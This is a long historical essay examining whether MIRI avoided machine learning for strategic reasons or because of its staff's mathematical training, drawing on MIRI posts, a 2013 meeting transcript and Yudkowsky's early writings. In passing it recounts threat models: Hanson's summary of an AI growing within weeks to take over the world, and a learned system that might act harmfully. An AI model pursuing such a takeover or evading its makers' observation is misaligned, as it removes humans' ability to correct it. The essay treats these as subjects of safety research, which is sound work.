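# Why MIRI avoided machine learning: research strategy or the skills of its mathematicians

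## The two explanations and the evidence that could separate them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. That year, it announced in a strategy post that it was cutting back its public outreach and turning to mathematical research (MIRI, 2013). AI advanced instead through machine learning, which MIRI mostly avoided. MIRI describes this as a deliberate choice about what would make AI safe. Critics say its members did mathematics because they were mathematicians, and found the reasons afterwards.

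Machine learning means building AI by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, the model is a neural network with many layers and a very large number of adjustable parameters. Gradient descent sets these parameters by measuring the network's error on examples, working out which way each parameter would have to move to reduce it, moving them all slightly, and repeating. Programmers choose the shape of the network, the data and the measure of error, but they do not write down what the network ends up computing. This is hard to work out from the parameters, a difficulty called opacity. In a comment on the forum LessWrong about MIRI's 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger observed that researchers understood the methods for finding solutions fairly well, but not the solutions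 found.

In its early years, MIRI aimed for "Friendly AI", a self-improving AI that reliably keeps humane values. According to MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014), research towards it often meant turning a philosophical problem into a mathematical one, and then into an engineering one. This work grew into agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein listed among its topics realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how confident to be in mathematical claims one has not yet proved) and "Vingean reflection" (how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself). *My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum, still divides most alignment work into theory of this kind and the empirical study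 of current systems.

One early problem in the programme was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the act is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, it would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it already proves. The agent can therefore approve a successor with weaker axioms but not, in general, one with the same axioms. Work on such a problem requires skill in logic, but no data and hardly any computing. MIRI came closest to machine learning in 2016 with the AAMLS agenda, a list of eight problems about aligning advanced machine learning systems.

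### The case for strategy and the case for skills

According to the strategy explanation, MIRI avoided machine learning because it judged other work more useful for safety. MIRI (2015) gave the fullest argument for that judgement, beginning with opacity. It argued that trial and error had served AI well, but that designers of a system more capable than themselves would need great confidence in it before switching it on, and that tests alone could not provide this. As an illustration, the essay described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting design had no capacitors, which human designers consider essential, and used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver to pick up and amplify a signal from a nearby computer. Engineers who tested the search on a simulated board without radio waves would have missed this.

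So far the argument could equally support working on neural networks until they became less opaque, which, as the essay acknowledged, many researchers were already trying to do. MIRI's reason for working on something else came from asking which problems would remain unsolved even if the task were much easier. A programmer given a computer the size of Jupiter and the single goal of making as much diamond as possible would still not know what to write. Known brute-force methods treat every possible program as a hypothesis about the world and keep those that fit the observations, without looking inside them. That is enough when the environment provides a score, but the diamond problem has no score. The machine must locate carbon atoms within its own model, and keep locating them after it learns that atoms have parts. MIRI saw deep learning as a powerful way of solving in practice what people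 could already solve in principle, and the diamond problem was not yet solved even in principle.

MIRI then kept only problems that were tractable, uncrowded (ordinary AI research would probably not get to them) and critical (nobody could safely leave them to a machine before solving them).

None of this required a low opinion of machine learning's prospects. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting between two of MIRI's leaders and three sceptics. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, guessed that the quickest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but thought that people who cared about safety from the start would build something quite different. The two sides agreed that learned systems were opaque but differed over where in an AI this mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky,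 MIRI's founder and best-known researcher, was willing to put a statistical vision system inside a Friendly AI. He worried about an opaque process controlling the system's changes to itself, and doubted that anyone could add safety to a large system assembled from many parts once it was built. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agreed that one could not see exactly what learned perceptual systems were doing, but doubted that an AI with such parts would necessarily be dangerous.

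The skills explanation says that MIRI avoided machine learning because its people were trained in mathematics and logic and preferred them. This doesn't imply bad faith, since people notice the problems they have tools for and sincerely find them important. The 2015 essay offers some support for this explanation. In it, MIRI said that it selected researchers for their proficiency in mathematics and computer science, and it defined a tractable problem as one open to productive mathematical research today. A laboratory of experimenters applying the same three filters, with its own idea of tractability, would have chosen different problems. At the 2013 meeting, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had already said that he was not sure mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

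A broader form of the charge is about culture more than competence. One critic of the essay on LessWrong thought it reflected an older style of computer science that prefers exact solutions, whereas machine learning accepts good approximations. Another commenter agreed, but blamed the whole small field of artificial general intelligence, which he thought had not absorbed the lessons of statistics. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a farewell post from 2015, accused the community around MIRI of drawing firm conclusions from thought experiments when it should have run real experiments. These complaints are about how MIRI thought, and they are evidence about why it chose its subject only if that way of thinking came before the choice.

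### How both can be true

Choosing work that suits an organization's staff can be a strategy. It can be based on comparative advantage, which means being better at one task than at others, compared with other people who could do them. MIRI applied the term to itself in 2013.

In an example with invented numbers, an hour of machine learning safety work by a specialist is worth 10, and an hour of mathematics by a specialist is worth 6. The group is 20% as productive as a specialist in machine learning and 50% as productive as one in mathematics. An hour of its time then yields 10 × 0.2 = 2 in machine learning and 6 × 0.5 = 3 in mathematics. The group should do mathematics, even though it considers machine learning the more valuable field and is less productive than specialists in both.

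Machine learning becomes the better choice if the group's productivity in it rises above 30%, since 10 × 0.3 = 3. The same happens if a specialist's hour of machine learning becomes worth more than 15, or an hour of mathematics less than 4. If a year of study raised the group's productivity in machine learning from 20% to 50%, each hour it spent there would be worth 5 from then on, against 3 for mathematics. Comparative advantage may therefore justify choosing mathematics this year but not for a whole decade.

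The calculation for hiring is different. An organisation with money for one more specialist compares the value of an hour's work by a machine learning researcher, 10, with that of a mathematician, 6. It should hire the machine learning researcher unless that person costs more than about 1.7 times as much per hour as the mathematician. A group that reasoned from comparative advantage and used these values would do mathematics and recruit machine learning researchers. If it did mathematics and recruited mathematicians, then either it valued mathematics more highly, or it could not attract or afford machine learning researchers, or it was not reasoning from comparative advantage.

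In the pure form of the strategy explanation, mathematics is the more valuable work. If mathematics is worth 10 and machine learning 6, instead of the reverse, the group gets 5 from mathematics and 1.2 from machine learning, and even a group equally good at both would choose mathematics. The 2015 argument is mostly of this kind, since it is about the problems rather than the people available to solve them. In the pure form of the skills explanation, either nobody does the calculation or somebody raises the value of mathematics until the result supports the choice already made. In an intermediate case, the group does the calculation honestly and includes its own skills as an input. We can distinguish these cases only by asking what MIRI would have done with different people or different beliefs.

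### Five points on which the explanations differ

| Point | If strategy explains the choice | If skills explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and hiring | The reasons are on paper before the mathematicians arrive | The mathematicians arrive first and the reasons follow |
| Whom MIRI sought | People suited to the problems it thought important, machine learning researchers included where a problem needed them | People resembling those it already had |
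| Newcomers with other skills | MIRI keeps its course and the newcomers adapt to it | The work moves towards what the newcomers do well |
| Similarly trained people elsewhere | They follow their own views about safety, and many take up machine learning | They stay with mathematics wherever they go |
| Changes of priority | The same people change their minds, through argument or new evidence | New people replace the old and bring other priorities |

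Early reasons for avoiding machine learning only partly favour the strategy explanation, because they may also reflect the writer's training and tastes. For MIRI, the reasons to examine are Yudkowsky's, from before it had much of a research staff. Recruitment is the most ambiguous of the five kinds of evidence. A group convinced that the open problems are mathematical will look for mathematicians, but so will a group of mathematicians who prefer to work with other mathematicians. Recruitment is therefore most informative where MIRI's own list of problems called for people with other skills.

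Better evidence comes from what happened when people with other skills joined. If MIRI's research shifted towards their skills, that would not refute strategy altogether, because in the example above a newcomer fully productive in machine learning ought to work on machine learning. A refusal to shift is easier to interpret. If MIRI took on capable programmers and still steered them away from gradient descent, lack of skill can hardly have been the reason, although taste might have been.

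If comparable mathematicians learned machine learning quickly after joining other organisations, that would show that MIRI's could have done so too, and that inclination or judgement, rather than training, explains why they did not. An employee answering questions under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* wrote that different people and groups inside MIRI had championed different projects. This suggests that MIRI's priorities changed more because new people took over than because existing staff were persuaded. However, this is one person's opinion, and an organisation can also pick new people because its priorities have already changed.

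### Cause, merit and memory

Knowing why MIRI chose agent foundations would not settle whether the work was worth doing. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected four arguments for the work, none of which depends on who makes it. The most modest is that the research yields some useful understanding along the way. The second, "deconfusion", is that nobody can align an agent while remaining confused about what agency is. The third is that the research might produce a theory of rationality precise enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up. The most ambitious is that it might produce a theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent, including one built from an opaque network.

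The objections also don't depend on MIRI's motives. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects such theories to stay too imprecise to build on. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy pointed out that closely related work, such as the idealised agent AIXI, does not seem to have been used in real systems. Others reply to the deconfusion argument that work on machine learning also makes people less confused. MIRI's choice could be right or wrong whether it came from careful strategy or from mathematicians' enjoyment of the subject. But the motive matters to outsiders who cannot judge the arguments and treat MIRI's decision as evidence of their strength, because the decision is weaker evidence if it followed from the mathematicians' training.

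Rice and Manheim also found that proponents sometimes used more than one of these arguments, or left unclear which they meant. This could be rationalisation, or it could be because several people agreed on the programme for different reasons. Many of the statements date from years after the programme began.

Memory is poor evidence of why MIRI avoided machine learning. In the comments on *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective of AI alignment, participants disagreed about whether MIRI in 2016 still planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. One commenter said it did and, when asked for a source, cited a plan from about 2013, the absence of any retraction that he could remember or find, and something a former employee had told him later. If people close to MIRI cannot settle from memory what it planned, their memory of its motives deserves even less trust. In the same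 discussion, an early contributor called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, which he loved doing. This fits the skills explanation, but it describes his own feelings in 2026, not MIRI's deliberations in 2013.

Everyone looking back also knows that deep learning succeeded. In 2015, one critic on LessWrong, who sided with the machine learning researchers, wrote that to his knowledge nobody sincerely believed that superintelligence built from deep neural networks was just around the corner. A reader in 2025 found this deeply ironic. Avoiding neural networks was less eccentric in 2015 than it looks now, and a witness who has forgotten that will tend to explain the decision by some peculiarity of the people involved.

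Documents from the time also have faults. MIRI published its 2015 essay as part of a fundraiser, which gave it a reason to present its choices as carefully considered. The 2013 transcript is better evidence in this respect, because MIRI's leaders were answering well-informed sceptics who interrupted them. Neither document can show that MIRI's stated reasons were its actual reasons, but both record what MIRI said before anyone knew how things would turn out.

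## The founder's training and early objections to neural networks, 2000 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute in 2000, had no formal training in machine learning or mathematics. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan wrote that Yudkowsky never attended college and had "the arrogance of the autodidact". Horgan also wrote that one of Yudkowsky's essays helped him understand Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability using new evidence. A mathematician's education therefore cannot explain Yudkowsky's choices. But people who teach themselves study what interests them, so it is harder to separate Yudkowsky's skills from his interests than it would be for someone who followed a syllabus.

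Yudkowsky rejected neural networks before the institute existed. In September 1998, a member of a mailing list suggested copying the brain's networks and predicted that memory, analogy and imagination would emerge. In his reply, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) described two paradigms in the field and called both "flat wrong". He said that classical AI treated thought as manipulating symbols by abstract rules, while connectionism held that nobody could program intelligence explicitly and that it had to be "caught in a neural net". Thought, he wrote, "has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK". He recommended following the example of Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter that breaks analogy-making into smaller operations.

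Yudkowsky objected that neural networks would not produce thought, and he did not mention danger. He dismissed logic-based AI at the same time, so he was not defending it as an alternative.

### A plan to build the AI itself

At first, the institute intended to build an AI. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, last modified in April 2001, assigned its design to a private research team. The goal was a "seed AI", a term he coined. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines this as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting.

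This plan gave him a reason, unrelated to safety, to avoid neural networks. A program that improves itself by rewriting its code needs code that its programmers, and later the program itself, can understand, and a trained network has little such code.

Yudkowsky added safety to his AI design in June 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the goals and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. This was nearly three years after his email, so he had rejected neural networks as a route to intelligence before he published a design for making intelligence safe. That order weakens the explanation that MIRI avoided machine learning purely as a research strategy, though he may later have found a better reason for a view he already held.

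Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* by claiming that the greatest danger of AI, by far, was that people conclude too early that they understand it. This warning about overconfidence applies to any method of building AI.

### The posts of 2008

Yudkowsky's longest discussion of neural networks was a series of blog posts in late 2008. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a later reposting for new readers, dated the first post to 17 November. In that first post, Yudkowsky complained that people who heard he worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems (programs that follow hand-written rules), as though these were the only choices.

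He then gave a competent history of the method. The perceptron of 1957 multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and gave one of two answers. It could not learn even "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, because no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones. Extra layers would help only if the units responded non-linearly, and nobody knew how to train such a network. Backpropagation made it possible to train one by gradient descent, calculating back from the output, one layer at a time. By Yudkowsky's count, this simple idea took seventeen years to find. He took the delay as evidence that mathematics advances slowly, and concluded that even people who thought AI was thirty years away had no excuse for putting off the theory of Friendly AI.

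In this post he objected to the way people promoted neural networks. Their advocates argued that logic had failed and that neural networks must therefore succeed, which doesn't follow. He pointed out that neural networks had also failed to produce general intelligence for thirty years, although he declined to draw any conclusion from that. He granted that backpropagation worked well on a wide range of problems. He even thought a neural network was easier to analyse than a logic program, because the network did its real work on the chip, where he could look at it, while the logic program relied on what its human operators had typed in.

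He also had no objection to learning from data. He wrote approvingly of Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different things depend on one another and can learn from examples in ways that follow provably from the axioms of probability. When somebody told him that Google's translation program was remarkable because nobody on the team spoke Arabic, he thought this no more significant than the poor chess played by the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue. On this view, the designers only needed to understand the algorithm. MIRI's later argument from opacity was different because it concerned not knowing what a system had learned, however well one understood the algorithm that trained it.

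In the sequel, *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky argued against expecting neural networks to become intelligent because they resemble brains. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that one might as well compare it to an earthworm's brain. He gave the example of early inventors who built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs, and whose machines did not fly. The Wright brothers calculated the lift of their aircraft without reference to birds. In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he similarly criticised people who praised neural networks for pleasant associations such as being decentralised. Both posts are about bad reasons for expecting neural networks to perform well, and neither gives a reason to think they would be dangerous.

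Yudkowsky first raised the danger of neural networks in the series on 7 December 2008, in the post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints. He recounted a conversation with a man who asked whether he was using neural networks. "I think emphatically not", Yudkowsky answered. The man was delighted that neural networks solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how your AI works is bad. Even if you could build one this way, he said, you could not predict that anything good would come of it, and it might go out and slaughter orphans.

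Most of the post, however, is about understanding for its own sake. He listed five proposals for building AI without knowing how intelligence works, including running neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, copying a brain part by part, and evolving a mind by brute force. He conceded that copying and evolution would succeed eventually, but complained that people made such proposals to avoid the problem of intelligence. He compared this to alchemy, in which people memorised many facts about acids that became much easier to work with once chemists understood atoms and molecules. This argument about how to make progress would apply equally if AI posed no danger.

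Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether such insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are separate questions. In a later discussion of the post, *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that nobody understood and that outperformed the alternatives. The reader was right about performance, but performance does not settle whether such an algorithm would do what its makers wanted.

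Hanson also gave the clearest early account of how the safety argument led to Yudkowsky's programme. As Hanson understood him, a single AI might grow within weeks from unnoticed to able to take over the world. Its makers could learn little about its later values by observing it while it was weak, and by the time it was strong, observation would come too late. Yudkowsky therefore saw little choice but to design a theoretically clean architecture whose values its makers could predict with something close to proof. In the replies that the book reprints, Yudkowsky argued with Hanson about economics and about how long a week is for a computer, but he did not reject this description of his plan. The description is good evidence for the strategy explanation because Hanson wrote it in 2008 as an opponent, with no interest in making the institute look thoughtful.

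Readers still disagree about whether Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail. Those who think he did point to his sarcasm, and to an earlier post in which he remarked that the idea had been around for three decades without producing general intelligence. Others say he was rejecting a bad argument for neural networks, and that their success would have been bad news for someone hoping for a clean theory. The posts suggest that he had low hopes for neural networks but did not claim that they could never work. His low hopes matter here because a researcher who expects little from a method gives up little by avoiding it, so a fairly weak safety argument is enough to put him off.

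### Recruiting before 2013

The institute's early recruiting did not favour mathematicians. An early document called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" fit a plan to write an AI by hand. By 2009, the institute was recruiting for other work. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time) suggested technological forecasting and academic papers about the risks of AI. In December 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* added popular writing and videos. It said theoretical computer science "would be helpful" for many of the questions papers might address, such as how fast an AI might improve and what goals it would be likely to have. In a comment on the forum version, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, someone who had taken part in the institute's projects told applicants that motivation and interest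 mattered most, and that they need not share the institute's beliefs.

These calls brought in hardly anyone to work on Friendly AI, and in late 2011 nobody on the staff had a doctorate. Luke Muehlhauser, who had just become executive director, took questions from LessWrong readers at that time. One reader observed that Yudkowsky's years of blogging, partly intended to attract researchers, had apparently not produced a single full-time one. Carl Shulman, an employee, did not dispute this. He wrote that Yudkowsky had done most of the work on Friendly AI, with a smaller contribution from Marcello Herreshoff, and that Yudkowsky had spent much of his time for several years on blogging and a book.

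In the same exchange, a critic cited Yudkowsky's remark in a talk that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of general AI. If so, the critic argued, researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work by the institute, yet essentially no academics thought it was doing high-quality research. He wanted mathematical results fit for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, or for the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*. Shulman acknowledged that the institute was poorly integrated with academia, but replied that the philosopher David Chalmers considered its decision theory a major advance, and he named several other academics, mostly philosophers, who had found its work useful. He thus answered the charge that no serious academics valued the work, but not the narrower point about machine learning.

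Shulman thought that, with enough money, the institute could assemble a team that included people with doctorates from the best AI and computer science programmes, or people whose mathematics contest results put them in the top one in 100,000. He had noticed talented people in mathematics and computer science taking an interest, some already doing doctorates in AI.

In 2012, Muehlhauser explained in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* that much of the work on Friendly AI and decision theory required new mathematics, so the institute recruited in mathematics and computer science. It wanted young people because they were more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and, he believed, better at inventing mathematics. One way to reach them was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, another plan from that year, proposed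 selecting candidates who were also altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined, and giving them a three-month trial.

### What the dates can settle

Yudkowsky had rejected neural networks by 1998, and by 2008 at the latest he had linked that rejection to concerns about danger. The institute still had almost no research staff in 2011, so the mathematicians who worked there from 2013 onward cannot have been the original cause of its avoidance of machine learning, though they may have helped to sustain it.

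The remaining explanation is Yudkowsky's own inclinations. Ignorance of neural networks is not a good explanation, since in 2008 he could accurately describe how they learned. But he wrote about them as an outsider to the field that built them, and reading about a method is different from using it daily. In the debate with Hanson, he described his career as an attempt to look inside the black box. Someone with that ambition would find a method that works without being understood both unsatisfying and unsafe. The December post suggests that he felt both, since it has a few lines on danger and pages on the value of insight. A skills explanation is still possible, but it would be about one man's taste in problems rather than mathematical training, which he did not have.

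The early documents also explain why MIRI avoided neural networks better than why it chose mathematics. In 1998, Yudkowsky proposed programming thought by hand instead, and in 2001 he proposed a cognitive architecture for a self-improving program. By 2012, the institute wanted new mathematics. Yudkowsky's demand that designers understand what they build was compatible with all three approaches, and would also have been compatible with trying to make neural networks easier to understand.

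## The turn to mathematical research in 2013 and the reasons given

MIRI decided in April 2013 to concentrate on mathematics, after three months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. It had previously divided its time between research, rationality training and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. By then, a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the training, and Singularity University had acquired the conference. MIRI also doubted that more public outreach would add much, because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were doing it with a prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI was left with research and had to choose what kind to do.

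### The alternatives to mathematics

MIRI chose among kinds of research it had already done. Expository research meant explaining existing ideas about AI risk to newcomers. Strategic research meant studying how technology would develop and which actions now would do the most good. Research on Friendly AI was either philosophy or mathematics, depending on how well anyone understood the problem. Nobody could yet state precisely how to extrapolate human values, so MIRI counted that as philosophy, whereas the Löbian obstacle was already a mathematical problem. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophy into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information in 1948.

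The list neither proposed machine learning nor ruled it out. MIRI started from the view that building a Friendly AI was a promising way to reduce the danger, and its reasons explain why it preferred mathematics to essays, forecasts and philosophy. They do not show that MIRI considered machine learning and judged it less useful for safety. If MIRI made that judgement before 2013, the record is in Yudkowsky's earlier writing, not in the plan that committed the organisation to mathematics.

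One reason for the turn to mathematical research was that MIRI thought good strategic research and good philosophical research on Friendly AI were hard to buy. It considered strategic research valuable if it was of high quality, and Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But few people had the knowledge and analytical ability to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. Introductory exposition was easy to buy, but MIRI expected more of it to add little because a survey article and Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence were about to appear.

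Machine learning would have done better on this test than philosophy, because universities were already training people in it and MIRI knew some of them. In April, MIRI did not raise the question of whether it could have interested or afforded them.

MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the field's technical side and MIRI's small workshops had made it a hub for the subject. Both points are true, but leading the field was not difficult when hardly anyone else was working on it, and the first workshop had taken place only the previous November. Still, MIRI was openly treating its people's abilities as a reason for its choice. This fits the intermediate case described earlier, in which a group reasons honestly about what to do and takes its own skills into account.

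### Academic traction

The remaining reason was that mathematics could get academic "traction" more easily than strategic research, which crosses several disciplines, is necessarily speculative, and rests on assumptions that many academics reject. MIRI argued that a mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precisely stated problem, and may want to work on it without sharing MIRI's views about its importance.

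MIRI's evidence was the reception of its first result. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, came to the November 2012 workshop with a possible way round this, in which the language assigns probabilities to its sentences and describes those probabilities to any finite precision. According to Yudkowsky's account, quoted in a newsletter (MIRI, 2013), he, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz then spent a week proving that one version after another would fail, until they found one that looked as if it might work. Yudkowsky said he was telling the story partly because it might help to interest a mathematician in Friendly AI. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on it. His comment was a good sign that the work could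 attract mathematicians' attention, but weak evidence that they would join the research programme.

By January 2014, MIRI's own experience had begun to weaken this argument. That month Luke Muehlhauser, still MIRI's executive director, discussed strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased summary. Muehlhauser said it mattered a great deal whether researchers asked how an AI would use a result. People who saw only an interesting logic puzzle could work all day on something close to MIRI's problems and produce nothing of value for Friendly AI, he said, and nearly all the new progress had come from people who were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI. So mathematicians had to share MIRI's purpose, at least while they worked, which removed part of the advantage MIRI had claimed for mathematics in April.

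MIRI carried on with mathematics anyway, which suggests that traction had not been the decisive reason. Muehlhauser told supporters in the newsletter that becoming an institute for the mathematics of trustworthy AI had been the goal "for roughly a decade". If so, the reasons given in April explain why MIRI made the change in 2013 better than they explain why it wanted to change. The earlier record only partly supports him. Yudkowsky had wanted to design a safe AI since 2001, but MIRI's calls for recruits did not emphasise new mathematics until 2012.

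The order of events favours the strategy explanation. In April, MIRI had not decided whether to hire any more mathematicians. It first wanted to use cheap workshops with different people to learn how to produce this kind of research efficiently. MIRI had written down its reasons before most of its mathematicians arrived. But two of those reasons, traction and the difficulty of buying other work, are about which people would be easy to get, not which problems mattered most for safety.

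### The meeting of October 2013

MIRI's leaders had to defend the new direction on 27 October 2013, when Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher there in biophysics. MIRI (2014) explained that it had recorded and transcribed much of the conversation, then edited and paraphrased the text for clarity, brevity and privacy. All five participants approved the accompanying summary, although Steinhardt and Yudkowsky could not agree on a common wording and each described his own position.

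In the transcript, which Open Philanthropy hosts, Muehlhauser guessed that machine learning would be the quickest route to general AI as part of explaining why MIRI was doing something else. He said that engineers who write autopilot software choose a design that lets them guarantee certain things about how the system will behave, even if another design would solve the problem with less effort. He thought the builders of a safe general AI would have to do the same.

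When the MIRI side later used the similar example of a Mars rover, Steinhardt objected that space is an unusually easy environment because there is little in it, so methods that work there might not extend to more complicated settings. Muehlhauser agreed that they would not extend easily, and concluded that a superintelligent system would need much more work of the same kind. Steinhardt agreed that it would need much more work, but thought that part of this work would have to be something other than formal proof.

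Muehlhauser gave several reasons for turning to technical research, and said they differed from Yudkowsky's. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress. He also expected to learn things about strategy from working on Friendly AI that he could not learn by reflection alone, such as how much harder it is to build than other AI. Finally, he wanted the cleverest people in the world to work on the mathematics and then think about strategy too, and he said technical work attracted "higher-g thinkers" (g means general intelligence) more easily than strategy did. He was starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book, and some workshop participants would join it.

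According to this last argument, mathematics was valuable partly because it attracted able people. Any other subject that attracted equally able people would have had the same benefit, but Muehlhauser compared mathematics only with strategy research. This argument prompted Steinhardt's doubt about mathematicians. He thought it was oversimplified because people differ in their skills as well as in their general ability.

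Yudkowsky gave a simpler reason. Civilisation was not dealing with the problem and he did not expect that to change, so MIRI should "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing a careless AI project, thirty years later, results that would make its system safe. Such a project would need to have worked with great concern for safety from the beginning. So he was trying to gather people who would do the research themselves, more than people who would influence others.

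If this is right, it removes one of the main reasons for studying whatever methods the rest of the field uses. Steinhardt disagreed. He argued that the more technical safety work people did, the later in a project they could add the results. He thought building safety in from the start needed the least technical work but far more outreach, because somebody would have to persuade the builders to do it.

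### Which researchers to approach

Everyone agreed that MIRI needed more researchers. Karnofsky asked whether it was more likely to find them by trying to interest mathematicians or academics in Steinhardt's field.

Yudkowsky did not choose, but replied that Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who had spent many weeks on MIRI's problems, might be developing the necessary skills, and that he would believe in such skills when he saw them. He meant the habit, routine among computer security experts, of inventing a scheme and then trying to break it, rather than skill in mathematics or programming. He thought that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never did this. Karnofsky answered that self-criticism is standard in any serious field, and that academics would apply it to Friendly AI once they took the subject seriously. Steinhardt complained that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people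 by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious.

Steinhardt argued that judging newcomers to Friendly AI by their first proposals was as unfair as comparing Yudkowsky with a machine learning researcher on how well each could implement an algorithm, since Yudkowsky "hasn't spent any time developing that skill". Nobody in the transcript disputes this description of Yudkowsky. Because Steinhardt offered it in support of another argument and not as criticism, it is better evidence about Yudkowsky's skills than most of what his critics have written.

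In another exchange, Steinhardt described learning systems that watch an expert drive a car or play a video game and infer the goals behind the expert's choices. This is close to MIRI's problem of how a machine could acquire human values. Yudkowsky said he had not heard of this as a kind of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), but he saw its limits at once. The system chose from a set of possible goals that its programmers had laid out, and they had also told it which roads were slippery. He said he would have been very impressed if it had formed the idea of slipperiness by itself. He could evaluate machine learning research when somebody described it to him, but he was not following it closely enough to know about work relevant to his own problem.

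The group returned to recruitment towards the end, when Karnofsky tried to list the questions still open. Muehlhauser was puzzled that anyone thought MIRI was ignoring academics, since he saw much of his job as engaging them, and Yudkowsky had just given a lecture at MIT. He suggested that they might only disagree about which people in AI to talk to. Amodei said that this had been his point, because subfields of AI can be quite different. Steinhardt added that he had been thinking of the contrast between mathematicians and everyone else.

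Muehlhauser called these "interesting tactics" that he would love to discuss, then turned to what he considered a more substantive disagreement, whether MIRI could safely work in public when somebody might use knowledge about Friendly AI to build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky agreed, since he thought about 90% of the work on Friendly AI would be building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. Karnofsky returned to the earlier point, recommending that MIRI spend more time with Steinhardt and other people who worked on AI, and focus less on whichever academics would pay attention. The discussion then moved to nuclear physics, asteroids and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky said much of his strategy came from the example of Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation that he said had tried to engage academics and failed.

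They never returned to the subfields. This is perhaps the most revealing part of the meeting for this report's question. MIRI's executive director could easily have said that MIRI had compared machine learning researchers with mathematicians, and given a reason for preferring the mathematicians, but he treated the matter as an implementation detail. He did say that he had discussed it with people before, so MIRI may have made a reasoned decision that isn't in the transcript.

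In a conversation with Steinhardt in January 2014, Muehlhauser said that program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that provably meet a specification, might be even more likely to be useful than MIRI's work on decision theory, though he was not sure. He imagined an AI with a small core that engineers had verified by proof, surrounded by whatever methods worked for vision and motor control. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt agreed about program synthesis and doubted that decision theory was relevant to AI safety at all. Muehlhauser nevertheless expected MIRI to specialise in subjects such as reflective reasoning, partly because of comparative advantage. He noted that program synthesis already received far more investment than Friendly AI.

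Here the head of MIRI suspected that another subject was more useful but still expected his organisation to work on the one that suited it. This is consistent with a strategic choice, since a small group can add more where few others work. But such a strategy depends on the group's skills, and MIRI with different staff might have drawn a different conclusion from the same premises.

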